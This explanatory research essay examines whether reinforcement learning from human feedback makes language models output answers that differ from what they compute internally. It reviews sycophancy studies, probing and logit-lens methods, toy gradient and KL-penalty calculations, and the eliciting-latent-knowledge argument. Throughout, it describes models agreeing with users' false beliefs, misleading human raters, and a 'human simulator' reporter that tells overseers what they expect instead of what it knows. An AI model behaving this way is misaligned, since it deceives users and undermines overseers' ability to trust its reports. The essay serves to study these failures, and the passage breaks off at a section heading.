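# How reinforcement learning from human feedback can separate a language model's computed answers from its outputs

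## What RLHF rewards, and what it means for an answer to differ from an output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the sort of behaviour that has made critics suspicious of RLHF. An assistant names John Donne as the author of his poem "Song" when the question is neutral, but when the user attributes the poem to Sylvia Plath, the assistant discusses it as hers.

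The transcript doesn't show how the model arrived at that reply. Its processing may still have favoured Donne until it produced the text, or the user's remark may have changed the answer itself. These are different faults. Critics suspect that RLHF produces replies the model's own processing does not favour, because the rating depends only on the reply.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The procedure starts from a base model, which developers have pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model continues the text it is given and does not necessarily answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore first train the model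 to imitate example answers, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning that uses no reward.

RLHF collects human judgement as comparisons between outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations for the imitation stage and then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. Each ranking can be broken down into pairs of a preferred output and a rejected one.

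To these pairs the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it returns a single number r for a prompt x and an output y. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the scores of two outputs to the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An output that scores one point higher than another is chosen about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so no particular score means "true". If the contractors prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a blunt correct one often enough, a reward model that scores the pleasant answer higher fits its data well.

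The last step optimises the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. The model generates outputs for new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The algorithm maximises the score minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from their starting values. This penalty can be very weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a report on early work at Anthropic, the penalty's coefficient was 0.001 and the distance from the starting policy typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point. The researchers remarked that they might not have needed it.

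RLHF in the broad sense includes two variations. Some developers use another AI model instead of humans for part of the judging. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

The score depends on the prompt and the text of the output, not on the model's internal activity. It also differs somewhat from what the developers want. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an output's correctness from the judgement of a person with limited time, and that judgement from the automatic score used in its place. Training optimises only the automatic score.

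### Rewards from an automatic check

For some tasks, a program can score the output in place of a human judge. It can compare a mathematical answer with a stored one, or run code against tests. Textbooks call these scores "verifiable rewards", though "task rewards" is plainer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task permits them, because a program returns the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit.

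The difference affects where the fault lies when a reward favours wrong outputs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, argue that when a task reward does this, somebody has specified the check badly, since a correct check would distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. A reward learned from preferences can favour wrong outputs even when every component works as designed, because it reflects what the raters liked. But a task reward also depends only on the output. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, the check rewards outputs that match it every time the problem comes up, whatever the model computed, and without any human preference being involved.

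Current models are usually trained with both kinds of reward. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million examples to imitate, then on about a million preference pairs, and then by reinforcement learning with task rewards on about 10,000 prompts. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used task rewards for most of its reinforcement learning and ended with a stage that combined them with preference-based reward models. The companies behind the leading commercial models have not published their full training recipes, so a gap between answer and output in one of those models is not by itself evidence against human feedback.

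### Three measures of a computed answer

The computed answer is the one that the model's processing supports. No labelled part of the network holds it, so researchers infer it in one of three ways.

The most direct way is to train a probe. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true or which of four options is correct. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the output of single attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Because a classifier can pick up accidental patterns, they compared the results with those from shuffled labels. Even a good probe establishes only that the information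 is present, and the rest of the network may not use it.

Token probabilities are closer to behaviour. Chen and colleagues ended every four-choice question with the first words of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that a letter would come next, and then compared the probabilities of the four letters alone. This format removes tone and hedging, leaving only a preference among the four answers. But when the prompt includes the user's opinion, the most probable letter is more or less the output, so researchers need to compare it with the result from a neutral prompt or with a free-text reply.

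The remaining measure is the conclusion of the written reasoning (also called chain of thought) that many models generate before the final answer. Anyone who can see the reasoning can use this measure. But the policy generates the reasoning too, so training can shape it just as it shapes the final answer.

Researchers can use two other tools to trace an answer through the layers. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the activations at an intermediate layer, as if processing stopped there, to get token probabilities at that depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers, Chen and colleagues found that the probabilities of the four letters stayed near chance until layer 16, after which one letter became more likely than the others. Activation patching tests for causes. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy activations from one run into the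 other, and see whether the output changes. When Chen and colleagues copied activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, the correct letter began to recover from about layer 12. The opinion was therefore having an effect several layers before the logit lens showed a preference for any letter. The logit lens misses information that is not yet in the form of a next token, so near-chance probabilities are weak evidence that a layer contains no information about the answer.

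An invented example shows that different measures of a model's answer can disagree. A user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation, and the model confirms it. A probe on the model's middle layers indicates Canberra. In a restricted answer format, with the user's remark still in the prompt, the model assigns a probability of 55 per cent to Sydney and 40 per cent to Canberra. In its written reasoning, the model writes that the Australian parliament used to sit in Melbourne and concludes that Melbourne is the capital.

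Whether the model knew the answer depends on the measure. If we use the probe, the model knew the answer and its output departs from what it knew. If we use the token probabilities, the output is just what the model computed. If we use the written reasoning, the output departs from a computed answer that was itself false. "The model knew" is shorthand for a result on a particular measure with a particular prompt, and readers can't check the claim unless it names both.

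### Four situations that look alike from outside

Agreement with a user's mistake can have quite different causes, and the text of a reply is a poor guide to them. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found this even within sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's stated view when the evidence or the model's own answer contradicts it. They studied three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the text told the modes apart with 57.8 per cent accuracy, while the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. The distinctions needed here are broader than theirs, but they are also hard to draw from the text alone.

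A model may adopt a user's suggestion simply because it has no answer of its own. To address this, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. But on a four-choice question, a guess will be correct one time in four. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, rearranging the options and keeping a question only if the model chose the correct text every time, whatever its letter. Reported rates of agreement should be read with such screening in mind. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, but that figure covers all the questions, including those the models would have got wrong anyway.

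Wang and colleagues' more interesting result concerns a changed internal answer. They applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without a wrong opinion in the prompt. Without the opinion, a preference for the correct option grew in the later layers. With it, that preference never became strong, and from around layer 19 the user's option dominated. Their title speaks of truth being overridden, which suggests that a finished answer gave way to another. The trace looks more like an answer that never formed. On this reading the output is a faithful report of what the model computed, and what it computed was wrong because of the user's remark. (The blind spot of the lens applies here too, so the correct answer may have survived in a form that it does not pick up.)

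An internal answer goes unreported when the computed answer stays correct by some stated measure but the output gives a different one. Chen and colleagues found something close to this when the user objected with "Are you sure?" and proposed no alternative. The model switched to a wrong answer, but probes showed that several attention heads still strongly encoded the correct one. The researchers think these heads encode the correct answer in order to suppress it. Whether the model still "has" the answer is debatable, since a probe on one component does not measure the whole network.

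To deceive deliberately, the model would also have to represent what the user is likely to believe and choose the output because it would lead the user to a false belief. None of the measures above establishes that a model chose its output for this reason. Wen and colleagues call the misleading outputs in their experiments "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend them. The term does not refer to the model's intentions.

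Critics say RLHF can lead a model to compute an answer internally without reporting it. This requires no intent. Training makes rewarded outputs more probable, so if agreement scores well, the model becomes more likely to agree. The earlier stages of processing may or may not change along with the output, so researchers have to measure whether they do.

### What the evidence has to settle

The case against RLHF depends on showing that a gap between a model's computed answers and its outputs exists on a stated measure, and that training on rewards causes or widens it, compared with the same model before that training. It also depends on showing that human feedback in particular is responsible, rather than task rewards or the imitation stage, which uses no reward.

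Whether training on human feedback causes sycophancy is less settled than its reputation suggests. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, scored three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After the imitation stage, the models already reached at least 92 per cent of their score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, OLMo 3 rose from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent with preference training, then to 93.5 per cent in its final version, after a stage of training on task rewards. Tülu 3's score on the same benchmark, by contrast, rose mostly during preference training. These scores measure only outputs, so they are evidence about where agreement comes from but don't directly show whether the model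 had computed a different answer.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, give later training a larger role. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Base models seldom gave up an answer because the user objected to it, whereas every model with further training showed this behaviour. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' test of user pushback, in which base models abandoned correct answers at rates of 59 to 78 per cent. The methods may explain some of the conflict, because base models often produce incoherent replies, which Yang and colleagues filtered out before scoring. But even if Yao and colleagues are right about base models, "further training" includes the imitation stage, so their result does not isolate the effect of human preferences either.

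## How a reward on outputs can open a gap, in theory

Several different changes inside a network can produce the same rewarded output, and the rule that trains the model doesn't distinguish between them.

### The policy gradient

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives output y to prompt x, and θ for the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning adjusts θ to raise J, the average reward over the outputs that the policy generates. The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Since the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of J is itself an average over outputs:

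$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

In practice, the training program samples some outputs, computes the parameter change that would make each one more probable, and multiplies that change by the output's reward. This is REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of the family. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its objective depends only on the expected reward, not on the base model. Later algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limit the size of each update, but the reward is still a number attached to a sampled text.

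Suppose that the early layers of the network, with parameters φ, turn the prompt into activations h, and that the later layers, with parameters ω, turn h into a probability for each output. The chain rule divides the update between them:

$$\Delta\omega \propto r\,\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \omega}, \qquad \Delta\varphi \propto r\,\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \varphi}$$

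The same reward multiplies both parts. If raters reward an assistant for attributing Donne's poem to Plath, training can alter φ until the activations represent Plath as the poet. It can also leave the activations representing Donne and alter ω so that the model names Plath anyway. Both changes receive the same reward. The amount of each change depends on the two derivatives, and therefore on how the network was arranged beforehand.

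A gap can also open between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. The log-probability of a whole output is the log-probability of the reasoning plus that of the final answer given that reasoning, and a reward for the final answer multiplies the gradients of both. Training may therefore produce more reasoning that leads to the rewarded answer, or it may make the rewarded answer more probable after reasoning that supports a different one. All of this also applies to a task reward.

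### A toy model

A toy model illustrates how the second kind of change can come to dominate, though it doesn't describe any real network. A question has two possible answers, +1 and −1. The model has two internal variables: t encodes the true answer, and s encodes the user's opinion. It answers +1 with probability σ(at + bs), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, so its more probable answer is the sign of at + bs. The weights a and b determine how strongly t and s affect the output.

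Raters give a reward of 1 when the answer agrees with the user and 0 when it doesn't. If users are right in a fraction q of cases, the expected reward and its derivatives are

$$J = q\,\sigma(b+a) + (1-q)\,\sigma(b-a)$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = q\,\sigma'(b+a) + (1-q)\,\sigma'(b-a), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = q\,\sigma'(b+a) - (1-q)\,\sigma'(b-a)$$

Training always raises b, because the slope σ′ is always positive. It can raise or lower a, because a larger a makes the model more likely to agree with users who are right and less likely to agree with users who are wrong. If users are right half the time and both weights are positive, a falls, because σ′ is larger near zero and b − a is nearer to zero than b + a. The model already agrees with most users who are right, so most of the reward it can still gain comes from agreeing with users who are wrong.

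Take a model that starts with a = 2 and b = 0.5, and let users be right half the time. Following the gradient gives this path:

| Stage of training | a | b | Agreement with a mistaken user | Pressure on t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0.50 | 18% | 0.30 |
| Midway | 1.46 | 1.46 | 50% | 0.37 |
| Late | 0.25 | 3.83 | 97% | 0.007 |

(The fall in a does depend on users being wrong fairly often. From this starting point, a would begin by rising if users were right more than about 68 per cent of the time.)

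The last column concerns the encoder, meaning the earlier layers, which compute t. The reward can influence the encoder only through the term a·t, so the gradient that reaches it carries a factor of a. For a mistaken user, the gradient's size is a·σ′(b − a) multiplied by the effect of the encoder's parameters on t. Late in training, a·σ′(b − a) is about a fortieth of its initial value. By then the output follows the user almost completely, and training has little further effect on the encoder. If t has survived to this point, a probe could still read the correct answer from the activations, even though that answer is no longer useful for earning the reward.

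However, t may not survive. The pressure on the encoder pushes t towards the user's opinion, and it grows before it shrinks. If the encoder learns quickly, t may become a second copy of s while a is still large. The model would then agree with mistaken users because it computes their answer, and a probe would find no correct answer. The user's remark might also enter the computation so early that t never forms, although the toy model assumes that it does.

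A small gradient means that this reward has stopped changing the encoder, but other parts of training can still change it. In a real network, the parameters that compute t are also used for other tasks, and training on those tasks can alter them. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, can gradually weaken a variable that no longer contributes to any reward.

Other prompts can have the opposite effect. A neutral question contains no opinion, so s is zero and the output depends only on the at term. If the reward favours correct answers to such questions, training keeps a high and t accurate. A user's opinion can still determine the output when one is given, provided b grows larger than a. Such a model would answer neutral questions correctly and defer to the user when they express a view, with t accurate in both cases.

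Besides a user's opinion, the variable s could encode an answer that raters find plausible or a wrong answer stored in an automatic checker. The toy model therefore explains how rewarding wrong answers might open a gap, but it gives no reason to think that human feedback is worse in this respect than a faulty task reward.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Nothing in the toy model holds the policy near its starting point. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty that does. With π₀ for the starting policy and β for the penalty's coefficient, training maximises

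$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by a constant Z so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

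Solving this equation for r gives r = β ln(π*/π₀) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. So π* maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

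A smaller β gives the reward more influence. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. But if the starting policy gives an output zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high that output's reward.

We can calculate the rewards that a set of comparisons implies from the usual training loss, which Lambert gives as −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each comparison. If a fraction p of raters prefers one output to another, the average loss is lowest when σ of the gap between their rewards equals p, so the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)).

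Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time and gives an agreeable wrong answer the other 20 per cent. Raters prefer the wrong answer in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7. The odds rise from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to about 14.4, so the policy now gives the wrong answer about 93.5 per cent of the time.

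Dividing by β has turned a modest preference among the raters into a near-certainty. With β = 1, the wrong answer would have reached only 27 per cent, and it would have become the more likely answer only once β fell below about 0.29. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule that, for two outputs, the optimum raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/β. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, if the starting policy gives the two outputs equal probability, an 80-20 split among raters becomes 99.9999 per cent to 0.0001.

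The same arithmetic can make a model more accurate. If 60 per cent of raters had preferred the correct answer, the wrong one would have fallen from 20 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Slocum and colleagues note that when raters disagree because they make random mistakes, exaggerating the majority preference removes some of the error, as a majority vote would. Where exaggeration does harm, they propose splitting the KL penalty into two parts with separate coefficients, one for staying close to the starting policy and one for keeping outputs varied. In the example, leaving the first at 0.1 and setting the second to 1 would produce the wrong answer about 57 per cent of the time, close to the share of raters who preferred it. The model would still give the wrong answer more often than not, because matching raters' preferences does not correct their errors.

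With a KL penalty added to the toy model and a reward of 1 for agreement, the optimal policy answers +1 with probability σ(at + (b + 1/β)s). Training leaves the weight on the truth unchanged and raises the weight on the opinion by 1/β. This is some reason to expect the encoder to survive. In the numerical example, a base policy that gave the wrong answer only 0.1 per cent of the time would end up giving it about 5 per cent of the time, while the 80-20 policy ends up giving it 93.5 per cent of the time. To reproduce both results, the trained network must still separate questions that the base policy answered with high probability from those it did not.

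When β is small, though, the KL penalty only weakly favours keeping t. At β = 0.1, the toy model puts a weight of 10.5 on the user's opinion and 2 on the truth, and it agrees with mistaken users 99.98 per cent of the time. If the network lost t altogether, its outputs would barely change, so the penalty for losing it would be tiny. Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, so it may not preserve the original computation even though the KL penalty leaves a use for it.

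### When training amplifies agreement

Real questions have many possible replies. Some endorse the user's belief, others correct it, and rewards vary within each group. Shapira and colleagues worked out what the KL-penalised optimum does to the overall rate of agreement. They consider prompts that express a false belief and set A = 1 for a reply that endorses the belief and A = 0 for one that doesn't. In the notation used above (their β is the inverse of this one), the change in the rate of agreement is

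$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_0}(A=1) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big) = \frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of agreeing and correcting replies under the starting policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) in the two groups. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example, with the correct answer's reward set to zero, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (57.7 − 1)/12.3, or about 0.735, which is the rise from 20 to 93.5 per cent.

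Shapira and colleagues observe that the product p₁p₀ is close to zero when the base policy is confident, and conclude that confidence effectively removes the effect. That conclusion seems too strong for the values of β that developers use. If the base policy gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time and everything else stays as in the example, the optimal policy gives it about 37 per cent of the time. The correct answer remains more likely than the wrong one only if the base policy's odds in its favour exceed exp(gap/β).

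When the penalty is strong and training moves the policy only a little, the exponential is roughly 1 + r/β, so the condition for agreement to rise is simply that agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean gap. It is easy to measure, but under harder training agreement can move in the opposite direction, because rare replies with very high rewards dominate the exponential average. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher mean, so light training increases it. Once β falls below about 3.3, the high-scoring corrections dominate and agreement declines. The high scores may also be errors of the reward model, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't correct for such errors when their distribution has a heavy tail.

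Shapira and colleagues trace the mean gap to the raters' comparisons, and only those between an agreeing reply and a correction can contribute to it. They average, over these pairs, the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean gap. Otherwise, it still predicts the direction of the gap, as long as the average is large compared with the reward model's errors on those pairs.

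Because the statistic averages log-odds, it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, 85 per cent of agreeing replies might beat a correction 62 per cent of the time, while the other 15 per cent are so bad that they win only 2 per cent of the time. Agreement would then win 53 per cent of comparisons, but the average log-odds would be about −0.17, so the reward model would score corrections higher on average. A finding that raters usually prefer agreement therefore doesn't establish that the reward model scores agreement higher on average.

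Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a false belief. A supportive reply may feel better, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception and mistake the agreeing reply for the correct one. They conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but they did not test this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes another source of bias, strain on the raters, which may affect many of them at once and so escape checks that look for disagreement among them.

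The analysis leads to a correction. On prompts with a false belief, developers would subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement is

$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

This penalty produces the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. In the worked example, λ* is 0.405, which is the whole reward gap, and the policy returns to 80-20. The penalty doesn't correct the 20 per cent of answers that were already wrong.

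The penalty formula assumes that developers can detect agreement and know which users hold false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model, a small classifier or a probe as the detector, and warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes. They did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward. Using the corrected reward to choose among sampled replies reduced sycophancy.

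The researchers used three open reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, to measure the gap in reward between agreeing with a user and correcting them. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong suggestion or an objection, and generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each. Mean reward was higher for correction on most prompts, but higher for agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The larger models were no better than the small one. Some of the measured gap may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two groups of replies and did not control for length or tone.

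They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without any training. As N grew, the share of selected replies that agreed with the user rose on prompts where agreement had the higher mean and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect under selection. The evidence from training is thinner because it comes from one pair of models with 8 billion parameters. The version trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version it started from. Correction had the higher mean on most prompts, so a rise in the overall rate needs some further explanation, such as larger gaps on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean.

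The theorem describes a model's outputs, not what happens inside it. A is a property of the text, and every term in the theorem is a probability or a reward of an output. Two networks with identical output probabilities therefore satisfy the same equation, even if one still encodes the correct answer and the other has overwritten it. Shapira and colleagues explain why a biased reward would make a model agree more often, but they don't show that the model's internal answer survives.

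### Eliciting latent knowledge

An older argument concerns whether human judgements can train a model to report the right answer when it already has that answer internally. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, so the forecast would still show a diamond and satisfy a person watching it. But the predictor produced that forecast by computing the consequences of the theft, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in its computation.

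The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, hoping that it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

Two different reporters would do well in that training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts and reports them. A "human simulator" takes the predicted video, works out what a person would believe after watching it, and reports that. As long as people label the scenes correctly, the two give identical answers. They differ when no person could detect a theft, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

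The toy model has the same structure if s stands for what the human judge believes. Subtracting its two derivatives gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = 2(1-q)\,\sigma'(b-a)$$

If the judge is always right, q is 1 and the difference is zero, so training strengthens both weights equally. Every mistake the judge makes favours b. Christiano and colleagues likewise point out that where people err, the human simulator copies the error and scores better than the direct translator. They set such errors aside for most of their argument because they find it worrying enough that even perfect labels don't determine which of the two training produces.

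Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the argument to language models. If people reward the answers they believe, a model can earn the reward by predicting what they will believe. Even training answers with no mistakes give the model no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true.

The argument requires a standard for what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while saying that the event did not happen. This is a stricter test than a successful probe, because the model must use the information to make its predictions.

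They also assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables that record how each depends on others. The reporter has to translate between two such graphs, and the predictor's may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond". Christiano and colleagues agree that real networks are messier, but they want a training method that works in the worst case, and a method that fails on a tidy example gives them little confidence about untidy ones. Their argument therefore shows that a gap can open but doesn't establish how often this happens. They say it isn't obvious which reporter the training would produce.

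A more important assumption for RLHF is that the model keeps computing the correct answer internally. The vault example builds this in, because the predictor needs its knowledge to make forecasts. A language model in RLHF may have no separate forecasting task that keeps the correct answer in use. Training on other prompts may keep it in use, and the KL penalty may help a little, but the encoder can also change along with the output. So the argument supports the claim that human judgement can teach a model to output what people believe, but it doesn't show that the model still computes the correct answer.

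Some replies involve improving the labels. A person could operate the vault, invent tricks that would fool other people, and label the resulting scenes truthfully. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best-informed person possible, and a powerful system might find tricks that no person understands. AI assistants could extend human understanding, but Christiano and colleagues answer that ordinary training may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than assistants could explain it to people. They accept that labels based on the facts, rather than on human judgement, would favour the direct translator. A correct task reward provides such labels, but only for questions that a program can check.

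Other replies would leave the labels alone and penalise some feature of the human simulator:

- Its complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the larger and stranger the predictor, the longer the dictionary, until imitation becomes the simpler option.
- Its computation. A direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, and a human simulator must reason afresh. This fails if the training questions are easy for a human-like reasoner. Christiano and colleagues found this proposal more hopeful than the others they had considered up to that point, and they left open whether a clever choice of questions could rescue it.
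- Its reliance on the finished video. An honest reporter could answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, it is settled that nobody will notice before it is settled what happens. A reporter that answers at the earliest opportunity would then report what people will believe.

The Alignment Research Center later offered a prize for further ideas. One proposal discussed in its *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on the video. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary a great deal but don't report what the internal state represents.

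Worst cases may also be a poor guide to the models people actually build. If a language model represents the world largely in human concepts, its concepts need little translation into human ones, and honest reporting may be the easier thing to learn. Christiano and colleagues allow that existing models may mostly use the same concepts as people, but think that some of the processing may be quite alien and that models may become harder to understand as they improve. Their argument can't settle this question, because the answer depends on what training does to actual networks.

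## Experiments that train models on human judgements

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues measured how far real raters favour agreement over accuracy, using data that Anthropic had already collected to train its assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of replies, each with a record of which reply a person had preferred, and had GPT-4 compare the two replies on 23 features. These included features of style, such as which reply was funnier or more assertive, and of content, such as which was more truthful or agreed more with the user's beliefs.

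They then fitted a logistic regression, which works like the Bradley-Terry model except that the score is a weighted sum of the features:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the regression's weight for that feature. On held-out pairs, the regression predicted the human choice 71.3 per cent of the time. A 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on the same data did so about 72 per cent of the time.

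Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. But at the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.1, a 56-44 preference for agreement would raise agreement with a mistaken user from 20 to about 74 per cent, if the replies differed in no other way.

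Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects on sycophancy when they optimised against the preference model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. They first tried best-of-N selection, with up to 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3. Stronger selection made the chosen replies less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had tentatively suggested, and less likely to repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. However, selection with the same preference model produced less sycophantic replies when the researchers put a request for truthfulness before the conversation, so the model's ordinary scores still allowed some sycophancy.

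During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' misattributions and to give kinder feedback on texts the user liked. Misattribution therefore fell when the preference model was used to select replies, but rose when the same preference model was used for training. Shapira and colleagues' condition allows for such reversals because it depends on the replies that the starting policy produces. The Claude 2 result does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because people judged helpfulness but an AI model judged harmlessness, and the model was already somewhat sycophantic before the reinforcement learning began.

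### Raters who miss the mistake

Sharma and colleagues also tested the Claude 2 preference model on 266 misconceptions, comparing replies that agreed with each misconception to replies that corrected it. The model scored the agreeing reply above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

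Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. When they preferred the agreeing reply, they probably failed to spot the error rather than wanted their own view confirmed, since none of them had stated the misconception.

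This test was severe because the researchers had told the model to argue for the misconception and had used a preference model to select the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Wen and colleagues objected that such experiments induce misleading behaviour on purpose. They wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF, with no instruction to mislead, would also make wrong outputs harder to catch.

### More approval without more accuracy

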